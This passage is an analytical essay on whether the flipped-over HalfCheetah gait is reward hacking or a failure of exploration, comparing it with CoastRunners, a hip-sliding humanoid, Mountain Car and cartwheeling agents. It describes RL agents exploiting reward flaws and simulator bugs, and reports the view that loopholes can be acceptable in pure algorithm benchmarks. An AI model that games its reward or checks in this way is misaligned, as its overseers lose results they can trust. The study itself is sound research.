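Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward, as the CoastRunners agent did. In the second, it exploits a bug or missing constraint in the environment, though the reward may be reasonable. They do not list the flipped HalfCheetah among their cases of flawed rewards. They put the humanoid that slid along on its hips in the environment category because the sliding appeared after the researchers removed a height limit.

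By analogy, a HalfCheetah on its back would belong with the humanoid, since both benefit from the lack of a fall rule. But sliding on the hips was a success for an algorithm that searches for varied gaits, while a slow flipped gait is a poor result for one that searches only for a high return.

Another way to classify failures, from a quiz that Krakovna wrote for a course exercise, describes specification gaming as a combination of incorrect training data and competent pursuit of a goal. The flipped gait fits neither part of this description well. If running earns more than wriggling, the reward gives the agent correct information about which is better, and an agent that moves at a fraction of a runner's speed is not especially competent.

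### Whether both explanations can be true

The reward could help cause the flipped gait even if it correctly favours running. Suppose it subtracted 3 for each step spent upside down. An upright runner would still get 5 per step, but an agent wriggling slowly on its back would get −1 instead of 2, which is less than the 0 for standing still. Running would still be the best gait, but training would no longer reinforce flipping over.

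Krakovna and colleagues define "task specification" broadly to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards, so a missing fall rule could count as a mistake in the specification. Irpan says that a good reward must encourage the right behaviour and still be learnable. HalfCheetah's reward might meet the first condition but not the second.

This broader view could make almost every failure of exploration count as specification gaming. On Mountain Car, for example, some agents learn to do nothing because using the motor reduces their reward. A bonus for building up speed might help them, but it would be odd to say that an agent sitting in the valley had gamed its specification. Even if a better reward would have prevented a failure, the agent didn't necessarily exploit the old one.

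The missing posture term helps make the flipped gait a local optimum, and poor exploration keeps the agent there. Adding a posture term or improving exploration can help, as the experiments with parameter noise show for exploration. Better exploration would only help more agents find the cartwheels, so to prevent those, researchers would have to change the reward, the episode rules or the simulator.

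### Whether the task asks for anything besides speed

Someone could object that HalfCheetah is a benchmark meant only to measure how well learning algorithms increase the reward. On this view, nobody has specified how the cheetah should move, so neither wriggling nor cartwheeling violates anyone's intention.

Krakovna and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that when researchers use a task only to test algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent succeeds through a loophole, and finding a loophole can even be a good sign. Zhang and colleagues present their cartwheeling agent in much this way, as so successful that it broke the simulator.

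Even if only speed matters, an agent that moves on its back at a fraction of a runner's speed has done badly. The objection therefore defeats the argument that the flipped gait is specification gaming, but not the argument that it is a failure of exploration.

Many users of the task also want more than a high score; Irpan, for example, wanted a running robot. Lambert and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the cartwheel experiment, call the cartwheels exploitative. They argue that the field has come to treat scores on these benchmarks as a substitute for real-world performance, and call for new simulators and tasks closer to real applications.
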